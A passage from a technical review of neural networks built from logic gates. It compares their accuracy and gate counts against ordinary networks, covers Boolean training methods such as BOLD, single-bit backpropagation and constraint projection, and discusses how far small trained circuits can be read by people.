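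Gerlach's training method therefore uses the score only to decide when to freeze a unit. Once the score of the most probable gate has stayed negative over several checks, the method freezes the unit to that gate, and the units that are still soft continue training with it in place.

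## How well do networks made only of logic gates perform?

The best published logic-gate network for CIFAR-10 appears to be a convolutional network from 2024 that classifies 86.29% of new images correctly with 61 million gates. The fully connected networks in earlier sections did not get far past 60%, regardless of the gradient estimator used to train them. Most of the progress since then has come from changes in how the gates are wired. Petersen and colleagues slid small circuits across the image, and other groups let training choose the wires. The accuracies below are for hardened networks unless stated otherwise.

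### Small circuits that slide across an image

A gate wired to two scattered pixels can detect a pattern in only one place. If the pattern moves slightly to the left, other gates have to learn it again. Ordinary convolutional networks avoid this by applying the same small filter at every position in the image.

Petersen and colleagues use a tree of seven gates as the filter. Four gates read eight bits from a 3 × 3 window, two more combine their outputs, and the last one produces the result. The wiring is still random and fixed, but all positions share the same seven gate types. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, and each first-layer tree learns from all of them. A chip that processes all positions at once still needs a copy of the tree for each, and the gate counts below include these copies.

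After each layer of trees, a pooling step takes the OR of four neighbouring outputs, which records whether the pattern occurred anywhere in a 2 × 2 block. During training, the soft OR is Gödel's maximum, which sends a gradient to only one of the four trees. The training program recomputes the other intermediate values when needed, which cuts its memory use by 90%. The average value after pooling starts at 66.5% but soon falls to about 50% as the trees learn to output 1 less often, so the repeated ORs don't turn nearly every bit into a 1.

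The CIFAR-10 networks have four rounds of trees and pooling, which shrink the image to 2 × 2. They then apply three randomly wired layers and count the ones as usual.

| Size | Gates | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.40 million | 60.38% |
| M | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| B | 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| L | 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| G | 61.0 million | 86.29% |

Removing pooling from the L network lowers its accuracy to 81.45%, and replacing its trees with single gates lowers it to 80.98%. Each tree normally reads from two of the channels (the separate maps of bits that the previous layer produces). Letting it read from eight lowers accuracy to 83.53%, perhaps because comparing two places in the same channel is more useful than comparing unrelated channels.

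The networks in the table differ in more than size. The three largest receive finer brightness values, which pass through hand-designed detectors for edges and curves. They were also trained to match the class scores of an ordinary neural network, called the teacher. Petersen and colleagues didn't report a version without the teacher, so it's unclear how much of the nine-point jump from M to B is due to the extra gates.

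Binary neural networks need far more gates than logic-gate networks to reach the same accuracy. XNOR-Net reaches 86.28% with 1.78 billion gates, 29 times as many as the G network. But some binary networks are more accurate, reaching 88.6% with about 4 billion gates and 91% with 87 billion.

Convolutional logic-gate networks also keep the speed that first motivated the design. On a reprogrammable chip, the B network classifies an image in 24 nanoseconds, whereas a binary network of equal accuracy takes 45.6 microseconds, about 1,900 times as long. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* describes a simulated custom chip that classifies 41.8 million handwritten digits per second on 84 milliwatts. Such networks could suit small sensors that must react quickly on little power.

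### Letting training choose the wires

Training can choose a gate's inputs in the same way that it chooses the gate. Each input of a gate gets a pool of candidate wires from the previous layer and receives their average, weighted by trainable softmax probabilities:

a = Σ p_j · h_j

where h_j is the value on candidate wire j and p_j is its probability. If four candidates carry 1, 0, 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the gate receives 0.6. Hardening keeps only the first wire, so the gate then receives 1. Soft wires therefore add a second source of discretization gap to the one from soft gates.

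*LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis) compares pools of different sizes on MNIST. The table shows accuracy for networks with 8,000 gates per layer, all trained on the same enlarged set of images.

| Candidates per input | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random wire | 91.48% | 94.83% | 96.83% | 97.69% |
| 8 | 97.17% | 98.43% | 98.60% | 98.63% |
| 32 | 98.15% | 98.63% | 98.77% | 98.72% |
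| 128 | 98.39% | 98.67% | 98.72% | 97.94% |
| All | 98.45% | 98.62% | 97.87% | 96.81% |

Choosing from only eight candidate wires raises the one-layer network's score by almost six points. A one-layer network does best when every possible wire is a candidate, but deeper networks do better with a small pool. Small pools also need far fewer trainable numbers. A 16,000-gate layer that can connect to any output of another 16,000-gate layer needs 512 million of them for its wires alone.

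In the one-layer network, each gate takes only two pixels as input, reduced to black or white, and 800 gates vote for each digit. The network still identifies 98.45% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, so a high MNIST score is weak evidence that a network can do much multi-step computation.

In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues obtained the same 98.45% with one layer of 8,000 gates, and 98.92% with two such layers. At first, when every wire was a candidate and the learning rate was the usual 0.01, accuracy fell from 98% with one layer to 82% with two, 45% with three and 15% with six. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 helped most. They also applied the straight-through estimator to the wires, because training with soft wires can produce a useful blend that no real circuit can reproduce.

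Constant gates were another obstacle, because they were the most common type in every layer but the last and passed on no information. Six layers of 8,000 gates reached 98.8% test accuracy when trained with no constant gates in the hidden layers, straight-through estimation for both gates and wires, and pass-through initialization. One layer trained the same way reached 98.3%, so depth added very little. Mommen and colleagues don't know whether this is a limit of logic gates or of their training method. Their figures are slightly optimistic because they are the highest test accuracies seen during training.

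Learned wiring also helps on CIFAR-10, though less than convolution does. The table compares the main results. The training times come from different graphics processors, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Data | Design | Gates | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fixed wires, 2022 | 384,000 | 98.47% | 5.3 hours |
| MNIST | Learned wires, *LILogic Net* | 8,000 | 98.45% | 4 minutes |
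| MNIST | Learned wires, *LILogic Net* | 32,000 | 98.95% | 57 minutes |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 1.27 million | 99.35% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Learned wires, *LILogic Net* | 128,000 | 90.61% | 3.6 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed wires, 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.14% | 90 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned wires, *LILogic Net* | 256,000 | 60.98% | 1.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 61 million | 86.29% | – |

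For the convolutional networks, Petersen and colleagues give the time per pass through the training images, which is about 30 seconds for the L network on one graphics processor. (The introduction to *LILogic Net* credits the 98.95% to 8,000 gates, but its results show that this network has 32,000.)

### What the gate counts leave out

When the circuits that count the votes are included, the 2022 network has about 13 times as many gates as the 8,000-gate network. Mommen and colleagues describe the reduction as almost 50 times fewer gates, but they compare 384,000 gates with 8,000, which leaves those circuits out. Petersen and colleagues estimate that counting takes about seven gates per output. The smaller network has 8,000 outputs, so its counter needs about 56,000 gates, bringing its total to 64,000. The 2022 network has 64,000 outputs, so its counter needs about 448,000 gates, bringing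 its total to 832,000.

The training data also differed. The 2022 network was trained only on the original images, whereas *LILogic Net* added rotated, stretched and distorted copies. With the same copies, a fixed-wire network needed four layers of 32,000 gates to reach 98.52%. In that comparison, learned wiring reduces the number of gates by a factor of 16, or between five and six if the counters are included.

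Comparisons with convolutional networks are even more misleading, because the convolutional gate counts seem to include the counter already. The largest convolutional MNIST network has 697,758 gates after simplification and about 80,000 outputs, and adding seven gates per output brings the total to the published 1.27 million. The smallest has 147,000 gates and about the same accuracy as the 8,000-gate network, which has 64,000 gates when its counter is included. The fair ratio is therefore a little over two, rather than the nearly 20 that Mommen and colleagues give.

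Chip measurements support the same conclusion. Reprogrammable chips consist of small lookup tables, and the 8,000-gate network in *LILogic Net* uses 14,076 of them, three quarters for counting. On Fashion-MNIST, the paper's 64,000-gate network matches a 384,000-gate one with fixed wires. It has six times fewer gates but needs only 2.3 times fewer tables (73,900 instead of 172,800).

### Learning from an ordinary network

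In 2024, Yue and Jha introduced differentiable logic networks, another design with learned wiring, for tables of data such as medical records or customer accounts. These networks learn the gates, the wires, the thresholds that turn numbers into bits, and which outputs vote for which class. Training adjusts the gates and thresholds with the wires fixed, then the wires with the gates fixed, and repeats. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha), these networks are smaller and more accurate on tabular data than ones with fixed random wires.

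Networks made only of logic gates are still less accurate than ordinary networks. Suh and Jha compared the two on 20 public datasets using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a common class doesn't dominate. The logic networks averaged 76.9%, and ordinary networks with three layers averaged 85.5%. The gap was small on some tasks and large on others, such as recognizing letters from measurements of their shape (72.6% versus 97.0%). The logic networks needed far less computation, mostly a few thousand basic gate operations per prediction, compared with at least 7 million for the ordinary networks.

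Distillation tries to narrow the gap by training the logic network to imitate an ordinary one. A label says only that an example belongs to class A, while a teacher might give class A a probability of 0.7, class B 0.25 and class C 0.05. Suh and Jha trained with the loss

L = α · T² · KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) · CE

Here CE is the usual loss on the correct label, and KL measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature T flattens both sets of probabilities so that the less likely classes have more influence, and the factor T² keeps this flattening from shrinking the gradient. α sets the weight of the teacher, which is needed only during training.

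They tried four variants. One searched for α and T together with the network's size and the other training settings. Another kept the original network and tried 25 combinations of α and T. The remaining two used the teacher in only one of the two training phases. The table compares each variant with the undistilled network, using figures calculated from their test scores.

| Variant | Better | Equal | Worse | Average change |
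|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything searched together | 10 | 2 | 8 | +0.2 points |
| Same network, 25 combinations | 11 | 0 | 9 | +0.9 points |
| Teacher only while learning gates | 9 | 1 | 10 | −0.6 points |
| Teacher only while learning wires | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0.0 points |

None of the four variants helps reliably. The largest gain was 15.55 points, on a liver-disease dataset, and without it the second variant's average gain would be close to zero. Suh and Jha find an improvement on most datasets, but they do so by picking the variant with the highest test accuracy for each dataset. With four variants to pick from, one would often score better by luck even if the teacher had no effect.

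They also suggest that distillation can save training time. On a dataset about income, a logic network took 13 hours to reach 82.64%, mostly because of a search for good settings. Another network, trained with a teacher and no search, reached 82.60% in 3 hours. The saving comes from skipping the search, but they didn't report how well a network would do without either the search or the teacher. The teacher took 5 minutes to train and scored 85.50%.

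### Translation and language

Language tasks require a network to remember earlier words, so Bührer, Plesner and colleagues added memory to a logic-gate network in *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. The same gates process each word of a sentence in turn, together with bits carried over from the previous step. The final bits summarize the sentence, and a second set of gates uses them to write the translation word by word.

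Each word enters as 1,024 learned values, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1 during training and which become bits afterwards. At the output, each of the 16,000 words in the vocabulary has its own group of 30 gates, and the network chooses the word with the most votes. These groups use 480,000 of the network's 1.53 million gates. Smaller groups would use fewer gates but reduce accuracy. In short trials, accuracy was 17.6% with 16 gates per word, 23.3% with 30 and 25.1% with 40. Because each word needs its own group, the output layer grows with the vocabulary, which is a problem for any language model that chooses words by counting votes.

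Bührer and colleagues tested the network on WMT'14, a standard set of English-German sentence pairs. They scored its translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. They also trained three ordinary networks in the same setting: a simple recurrent network, a GRU (a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory) and a small transformer.

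| Model | BLEU | Correct next words |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.98 | 35.3% |
| GRU | 5.41 | 34.2% |
| Logic-gate network, soft | 5.00 | 30.9% |
| Simple recurrent network | 4.59 | 29.6% |
| Logic-gate network, hardened | 4.39 | 27.7% |

The soft network comes close to the GRU, but the hardened one scores below even the simple recurrent network. All of these scores are very poor. The original 2017 transformer scored 28.4 on English-German WMT'14, and translations with a BLEU score of 5 are mostly unusable. Every model was held back by its small size and by seeing only sentences of up to 16 words. The results show that a logic-gate network can learn something about translation, but not how it would compare with a good translator.

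Logic gates did much better at plain memory. In one test, the network had to repeat a sentence after a delay of 12 words. It got 64.6% of the words right, compared with 28.1% for the GRU and 2.1% for the simple recurrent network. Copying bits is easy for gates, but the logic network also had far more room to store them, because its decoder carries 48,000 values from one step to the next while the ordinary networks carry 256 numbers.

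Warren (2025), in *Compact, Fast, and Low-Energy Language Modeling with Differentiable Logic Network Transformers*, replaced the feed-forward layers of a pretrained transformer with differentiable logic networks but kept ordinary arithmetic for attention. This Princeton thesis reports performance similar to the original model's on GLUE, a set of English tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks require choosing between a few answers, which is much easier than predicting the next word. Warren inferred the new model's savings in memory, time and energy.

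*Predicate Neuron* (2026) tests next-word prediction by adding logic layers to a small transformer and training it on Wikipedia articles. After ten passes through the text, the loss was 3.82, compared with 3.87 for the transformer alone (perplexities of about 45.5 and 47.9). This improvement of 0.05 is not much larger than the reported variation of 0.03 in the loss. Because the added layers sit inside an ordinary transformer, the result is only weak evidence of how well gates could perform alone.

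As of October 2026, no published language model appears to predict text with hard gates alone. The closest is still the hardened translator with a BLEU score of 4.39.

### How far behind are they?

On MNIST, logic-gate networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but almost any method does well there. On CIFAR-10, the best logic-gate network makes about twice as many errors as ordinary convolutional networks did in 2015, when they passed 93% accuracy. The gap tends to widen as the task gets harder, although researchers have also put much less work and computing power into logic-gate networks.

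None of the networks in this section was tested on full-size photographs, such as those in ImageNet, or on speech or long documents. Petersen and colleagues mention locating objects in an image as future work. *LILogic Net* stops at 256,000 gates because the number of possible circuits grows quickly. None of these experiments combines learned wires with convolution, the two changes that helped most. Mommen and colleagues expect that combining them would considerably reduce the 61 million gates of the best CIFAR-10 network.

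## Can Boolean networks be trained without relaxing the gates?

Boolean networks can be trained without soft gates, although nearly every network in the previous sections used them, if only to supply slopes for the backward pass. No published method that avoids soft gates yet works at scale and also produces a circuit of simple gates. BOLD trains large image networks, but each unit takes a vote among hundreds or thousands of bits, and parts of the network use decimal numbers. Purely Boolean backpropagation uses only bits and has reached 75% on MNIST. A third method treats training as a constraint problem and finds exact circuits of simple gates, but so far only with up to a couple of hundred units.

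### Flipping weights instead of nudging them

Binary neural networks are usually trained with a floating-point copy of every weight. Gradient descent adjusts the copy, and the forward pass uses only its sign. *B⊕LD* (Nguyen, Ocampo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, Boolean Logic Deep Learning (BOLD), that removes these copies and replaces the gradient with a Boolean variation.

A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but a bit can only flip. Write δ(a → b) for the direction of a change: +1 if b is larger than a, −1 if it is smaller, and 0 if they are equal. The variation of a function f with respect to a bit x is then

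f′(x) = XNOR(δ(x → not x), δ(f(x) → f(not x)))

The variation of f with respect to x is +1 if f moves in the same direction as x, −1 if f moves in the opposite direction, and 0 if f doesn't change. For example, XOR(x, a) copies x when a = 0, so its variation is +1, and inverts x when a = 1, so its variation is −1. The variation of AND(x, a) is 1 when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. The soft XOR and AND have the same slopes when their inputs are bits, so for a single gate the variation gives the same information as the soft slope.

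Variations also obey a chain rule:

(g ∘ f)′(x) = XNOR(g′(f(x)), f′(x))

If f changes in the opposite direction to x, and g changes in the opposite direction to f, then g changes in the same direction as x. If we write true as +1 and false as −1, XNOR is multiplication, so this rule is the chain rule of calculus with derivatives restricted to −1, 0 and +1.

A BOLD unit typically applies XNOR to each input and its weight, counts the matches, and outputs 1 if the count reaches a threshold. Flipping one bit changes the count by one, which changes the output only if the count is at the threshold or just below it. The chain rule for counts doesn't cover those two cases, because it requires the next function to respond equally to a step up and a step down. At all other counts, the variation of the threshold function is zero. Training a deep network therefore seems to need more than the exact rule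 to carry a signal through the thresholds.

To update a weight, BOLD adds up over the training batch how the loss would change with that weight. It flips the weight if the total has the same sign as the weight. Suppose a weight is +1, and four examples give these values:

| Example | Input | Change in loss as the count rises | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
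| 3 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.2, so the loss rises with the weight, and flipping the weight to −1 should lower it. To avoid flipping back and forth, BOLD keeps a running total for each weight:

m ← βm + ηq

Here q is the new running total, η is a step size, and β is the share of the layer's weights that did not flip at the last step. If the previous total was −0.5, β is 0.99 and η is 1, the new total is −0.295. Its sign differs from the weight's, so the weight stays at +1. After a flip, the total resets to zero.

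The sum q is exactly the gradient that backpropagation would calculate for an ordinary linear layer with weights of ±1. BOLD is therefore closer to gradient descent than its Boolean notation suggests, but it uses the gradient to flip bits instead of adjusting decimal weights. Nguyen and colleagues prove a convergence bound with one error term that doesn't shrink with more training, which they attribute to the discrete weights.

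### How well BOLD works, and what stays real-valued

Nguyen and colleagues trained BOLD on ImageNet, a far harder test than any in the previous section, and compared it with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network. The energy figures are estimates for one training step on a graphics processor, because no chip is yet designed for this kind of training.

| Network | Accuracy | Estimated energy |
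|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 69.7% | 100% |
| BOLD, same width, with batch normalization | 51.8% | 3.9% |
| BOLD, four times as wide | 66.9% | 24.5% |
| BOLD, four times as wide, trained with a teacher | 70.0% | 24.5% |

Batch normalization rescales a layer's values to a standard range, using decimal arithmetic. BOLD matches the ordinary network only when it is four times as wide and is trained to imitate a larger ordinary network. Quadrupling the width multiplies the number of weights in most layers by about sixteen, so the one-bit weights take about half as much memory as the original 32-bit ones.

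On CIFAR-10, BOLD reaches 90.29% accuracy without batch normalization and 92.37% with it. The ordinary network reaches 93.80%, and the best logic-gate network reaches 86.29%.

Language was harder. BERT, a transformer that classifies English text, averages 83.9 on the GLUE tasks, and the BOLD version averages 70.9. BiT, a binary version of BERT that, unlike BOLD, keeps decimal copies of its weights, averages 71.0. Removing the copies therefore made almost no difference, but making the weights and activations binary lowered the average by about 13 points. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the score fell from 59.7 to 27.1.

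None of these networks is fully Boolean. The first and last layers keep decimal weights and train with Adam. Training also uses 16-bit numbers for the backward signals and keeps a decimal running total m for each weight, though m isn't a copy of the weight. The hidden layers compute with bits, but their units are not simple gates. In the wide ImageNet network, a 3 × 3 filter that reads 256 channels counts matches between 2,304 pairs of bits.

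*Highly Efficient and Effective LLMs with Multi-Boolean Architectures* (Tran and Nguyen, 2025) later extends this work to large language models, but moves further from Boolean computation. It uses Boolean weights but keeps the activations real-valued, so XNOR with a weight only keeps or reverses an activation's sign. The method approximates each weight matrix by a matrix of signs and a scaling factor for each row and column. For example, the rows (0.9, −0.6) and (−0.3, 0.2) have the signs (+, −) and (−, +), and row factors of 3 and 1 and column factors of 0.3 and 0.2 reproduce the sizes exactly. Weight matrices in practice don't factor exactly, so the method approximates the remaining error with a second matrix of signs, and if necessary a third. The compressed model then learns to imitate the original.

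Tran and Nguyen report better results than recent low-bit compression methods. They aim to make models smaller and less computationally demanding, and their method produces an ordinary transformer with compressed weights, not a logic circuit.

### Sending a single error bit backward

Golbert (2025), in *Practical Boolean Backpropagation*, uses only bits in both training and the finished network. Every unit has the form

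y = ((x₁ AND w₁) OR (x₂ AND w₂) OR … OR (xₙ AND wₙ)) XOR b

The weight bits select which inputs the unit reads, and b determines whether the unit inverts the result. Each trained unit is therefore an OR or NOR of selected inputs, and layers of such units can express any Boolean function.

Suppose a unit has the weights 100101 and b = 0, and sees three training examples:

| Input | Output | Target |
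|---|---|---|
| 110101 | 1 | 1 |
| 001000 | 0 | 1 |
| 000001 | 1 | 1 |

Only the second output is wrong. Changing w₃ to 1 corrects it without affecting the other two, so the method makes that change. (Golbert uses the same numbers in a worked example but changes w₁ and w₄ to 0, which leaves the error in place. His formal definition leads to w₃.)

If a fourth example has the input 011000 and the target 0, changing w₃ would correct the second example's output but make the fourth's wrong, so the method leaves the weights alone. It also leaves b alone, because it flips b only when every output is wrong. It then looks for a bit to flip in the second example's input. Flipping x₁, x₄ or x₆ to 1 would correct the output. The method rules out any of these flips that would make another unit's correct output wrong, then picks one of the rest at random. It treats the chosen bit as an error in the previous-layer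 unit that produced it, and repeats the procedure there.

Golbert tested a version that considers only single-bit changes and accepts one if it corrects at least one error and spoils no correct output. Spoiling a single correct output can rule out a change that would fix a thousand errors, because bits can't record how much a change helps. A more general version searches for the largest compatible set of corrections, but that search takes a lot of computation, and how to make it efficient is an open question.

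The only reported result is 75% accuracy on MNIST, from a four-layer network with about 60 million weight bits trained for 30 minutes on a laptop. Golbert gives no baseline, but the 8,000-gate network described in the previous section reached 98.45%. This experiment does not support his suggestion that the method can compete with ordinary backpropagation on some tasks. The network's calculations are exact and its units have a simple logical form, but a unit in the first layer can combine up to 6,272 inputs.

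### Training as a constraint problem

Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, do without a loss and its gradient. Their units take and return values of −1 and +1:

y = sgn(w · x)

where w is a list of decimal weights and sgn gives the sign of the weighted sum. Every unit also receives a constant input of −1. Training has to find weights that give the correct outputs for all the examples.

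The method gives each unit a separate copy of its weights, inputs and output for every training example. These copies must satisfy two constraints:

- Constraint A: each output is the sign of its weighted sum, and the size of that sum is at least a margin μ.
- Constraint B: connected values are equal, a unit's weights are the same for every example, and the squares of its m weights add up to m.

The training data fix the network's inputs and outputs. Either constraint is easy to satisfy on its own, because A applies to each copy separately and B mostly requires averaging, but it is hard to satisfy both at once.

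Let z be the list of all these numbers, and let P_A(z) be the nearest point to z that satisfies constraint A. P_B does the same for constraint B. The reflect-reflect-relax method (RRR) repeats the update

z ← z + β · (P_B(2P_A(z) − z) − P_A(z))

with a step size β. The distance between the two projected points is the gap. When it reaches zero, one point satisfies both constraints and training is finished.

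A toy problem with two copies of one bit shows the steps. Constraint A requires each copy to be −1 or +1, and constraint B requires them to be equal. Start at z = (0.6, −0.2) with β = 0.2:

1. P_A rounds z to (1, −1).
2. Reflecting z through that point gives (1.4, −1.8).
3. P_B averages the two reflected values to give (−0.2, −0.2).
4. The difference between the points from steps 3 and 1 is (−1.2, 0.8), so z moves to (0.36, −0.04).

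The next update moves z to (0.128, 0.128). Both copies now round to 1, and further updates bring z to the solution (1, 1).

A simpler method projects onto A and B in turn, but it can get stuck where the two sets come close without meeting. In RRR, the remaining gap keeps moving z until it leaves such a place, but RRR is not guaranteed to find a solution.

### Why a large margin produces simple gates

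The margin μ limits how many inputs a unit can use. Elser and Lal set μ = √(m/σ), where the user chooses σ. They prove that a unit then has at most σ relevant inputs, meaning inputs that can affect its output.

Suppose a unit has n relevant inputs, and the weakest has a weight of size w_min. Because this input can change the output, the other inputs must sometimes add up to less than w_min in size. One value of the weakest input then brings the total to within w_min of zero, so the margin can't exceed w_min. The squares of the weights add up to m, so w_min is at most √(m/n). This gives √(m/σ) ≤ √(m/n), and so n ≤ σ.

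With σ = 3 and five inputs, the required margin is about 1.29. Three equal weights of 1.29 meet it, because a vote of two against one leaves a sum of 1.29. Five equal weights of 1 don't meet it, because a vote of three against two leaves only 1. The only possible units are a majority vote of three inputs and a copy or inversion of one. If one of the three inputs is the constant, the majority vote becomes AND or OR. No single unit can compute XOR, so it requires several.

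This guarantee holds only if training shows the unit every combination of its relevant inputs. In *Machine-learnable Sets* (2026), Elser and Lal found an exception in networks that compress mirror-symmetric patterns of black and white pixels, some with the contrast reversed in one half. With σ = 3, many units still used four inputs:

y = sgn(a + a′ + b − b′)

Here a′ and b′ are the mirror images of pixels a and b. In a valid pattern, both pairs match or both differ, so the sum is always −2 or +2 and the margin is large. If one pair matches and the other differs, the sum can be zero, which leaves the unit's output undefined. The unit works on every valid pattern but isn't a complete Boolean function of its four inputs.

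### Which circuits the method has found

The table shows the main experiments of Elser and Lal. The network column gives the number of units in each layer after the input.

| Problem | Network | Training examples | Projection method | Gradient baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 2-bit numbers | 4, 4, 4 | all 16 | exact | none |
| Multiply two 3-bit numbers | 12, 12, 12, 6 | all 64 | exact | none |
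| Compress 32 random 32-bit patterns to 5 bits | 5, 32, 32 | all 32 | exact | none |
| Recover a random circuit with 32 inputs | five layers of 32 | 256 or more | approaches 100% on new inputs | no sign of reaching 100% |
| Learn one step of rule 30 on 16 cells | 32, 32, 16 | 96 | learns the rule | also learns the rule, with a sparsity penalty |

The 2-bit multiplier is small enough to check by hand. It contains eight ANDs, one OR, three units that copy their input, and three inversions. It is correct and compact but not minimal, since seven gates would be enough if XOR and "A AND NOT B" were available. The 3-bit multiplier took about 500,000 iterations. With one fewer hidden layer, the gap never closed, which suggests that no such circuit exists but doesn't prove it.

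The compression network is an autoencoder, which must squeeze each pattern through a narrow layer and then reproduce it. Early autoencoders trained by backpropagation sometimes used the value 1/2 in this layer, whereas the projection method found codes made entirely of bits, though it needed an extra layer to decode random patterns. In tests of the decoder alone, all 20 attempts succeeded with σ = 5 and none succeeded with σ = 7. Since σ = 7 allows every solution that σ = 5 does, stricter constraints can apparently make the search easier.

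The random circuits test whether the method can infer a rule from a few examples. Elser and Lal estimate that about 1,868 bits of information specify such a circuit. Each example supplies about 10.6 bits for circuits with AND and OR gates, so at least 176 examples should be necessary. For circuits with majority gates, the figures are 14.2 bits and 132 examples. Accuracy on new inputs did improve sharply between 128 and 256 examples. The trained weights don't always match the original circuit, because two units that always carry the same value can share a connection.

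Rule 30 updates each cell in a row to x XOR (y OR z), where x, y and z are the old values of its left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour. Tracing the large weights back from one output of the trained network led to the correct three cells and a small circuit for the formula. Another output used a different circuit for the same rule.

The gradient baseline was an ordinary neural network trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. With a sparsity penalty that pushes all but a few large weights per unit towards zero, it learned one step of rule 30 from 96 examples. When trained to predict two steps at once, it struggled to fit even the training examples. Elser and Lal didn't tune the penalty for each task, and they didn't test a logic-gate network with soft gates. Their results therefore don't show that the projection method beats the methods in the previous sections.

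The method also currently scales poorly because it stores separate weights and inputs for every training example. For a fully connected layer from 784 pixels to 8,000 units, training on the 60,000 MNIST images would require storing about 750 billion numbers. Elser and Lal propose working with part of the data at a time and spreading the calculation over many processors, but their current program uses a single processor core.

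Real data add another difficulty, because there may be no exact circuit to find. In *Machine-learnable Sets*, Elser and Lal trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits reduced to 8 × 8 black-and-white pixels. With a 12-bit middle layer, it reproduced 86.2% of the training pixels. They raised this to 98.8% by repeatedly replacing the images with the network's own outputs and training a new network on them. This made the data easier to learn but changed some of the digits, turning 8s into 3s and 4s into 9s.

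### Evolutionary search and exact solvers

Evolutionary search also needs no soft gates. As an earlier section showed, it can build a ten-input AND step by step, but it gets no stepwise guidance towards a ten-input XOR. Nguyen and colleagues describe evolutionary training of binary networks as limited in performance and scale.

An exact solver instead turns the whole training problem into one logical formula. The unknowns are each gate's truth table, wiring and output on each example, and the formula requires the final outputs to be correct. A satisfiability solver then finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. This method can prove that no circuit of a given size fits the examples, whereas a persistent gap in RRR is not proof of that.

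The formula grows with the size of the circuit and the dataset, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. A 12-gate circuit for 2-bit multiplication has 192 unknown gate outputs. An 8,000-gate digit classifier trained on all of MNIST would have 480 million.

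## When can a person read a trained logic network?

A person can read a trained logic network if it has at most a few dozen gates and its inputs have names. The small multipliers in the previous section are this size. So is the five-gate circuit that Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues trained by gradient descent to draw a checkerboard in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025). Image classifiers have thousands or millions of gates, and researchers disagree about whether exact logic makes networks of that size any easier to understand.

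### Five gates that draw a checkerboard

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Miotti and colleagues represent each cell's state as a list of bits and the rule as a logic-gate network. Small trees of gates compare a cell with its neighbours, and a larger network combines the results with the cell's old state to produce the new one. Every cell runs the same circuit, so a reader only has to understand one copy.

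In the checkerboard experiment, each cell had eight bits, one of them visible. The 16 × 16 grid started from random bits, and the loss compared the visible bits with the target only after 20 steps. The target had squares two cells wide. The trained network contained 22 gates that did something other than copy a bit, and removing those with no route to the output left five. (Some drawings of the circuit show a sixth, an AND, which is redundant.)

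A hand-made circuit shows how so few gates can be enough. It isn't the one that training found, but it draws the same kind of pattern. Each cell has a visible bit v and four hidden bits, p, q, r and s, and everything outside the grid counts as 0. The rule is:

- new p = q of the left neighbour
- new q = NOT p of the left neighbour
- new r = s of the neighbour below
- new s = NOT r of the neighbour below
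- new v = (p of the left neighbour) XOR (r of the neighbour below)

Two of these lines only copy a bit, so the circuit has three real gates. In the first column, p and q settle at 0 and 1 because the left neighbour is outside the grid. The second column then settles at 1 and 1, the third at 1 and 0, and the fourth at 0 and 0, and then the cycle repeats. The bit p therefore forms vertical stripes two cells wide, r forms horizontal stripes in the same way, and XOR combines them into a checkerboard.

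Someone who understands this rule can predict its behaviour without running it. The pattern grows from the bottom left to the top right and fills a 16 × 16 grid in 16 steps and a 64 × 64 grid in 64. The starting bits don't matter, because no cell's new state depends on its old one. A cell stuck at 0 would restart the cycle at its position, so it would usually spoil the pattern to its right and above it.

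The trained circuit also grew its pattern from the bottom left to the top right, and it worked on a 64 × 64 grid when it ran for four times as many steps. But it kept the damage from spreading when many cells were permanently disabled, so it seems to work differently from the hand-made circuit.

### What simplification removes

Pruning the checkerboard circuit from 22 gates to five is an example of logic simplification, which makes a circuit smaller without changing its output on any input. Some of the usual steps are:

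- Replace a copying gate with a wire.
- Remove constants. For example, "A AND True" is just A.
- Remove gates with no route to the output.
- Merge gates that always give the same result.
- Rewrite longer expressions. For example, "(A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)" is also just A.

An ordinary neural network offers few such opportunities, because removing even a small weight usually changes the output slightly.

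*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* simplifies its trained networks with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. Of the 20 networks trained without a teacher, each on a different table of data, ten needed fewer than 90 operations per prediction (including gates, comparisons and additions). The smallest network in the study predicts diabetes with nine operations. A person can read it, but its balanced accuracy is 85.8%, compared with 94.9% for an ordinary network.

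Suh and Jha also trace one prediction by hand. A network with 22 operations and 93.6% balanced accuracy uses four features to recognize hepatitis C. For one patient, it counts eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". The disease votes come from these conditions:

- alkaline phosphatase above about 40.6 units per litre
- aspartate aminotransferase no higher than about 55.1
- gamma-glutamyl transferase no higher than about 36.2

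High levels of the last two enzymes are common signs of liver damage, so a doctor might ask why lower levels count towards disease. A benefit of a readable model is that doctors can ask such questions. But the explanation leaves out the conditions behind the seven healthy votes, so another patient could meet all the conditions above and still get more votes for "healthy" than for disease.

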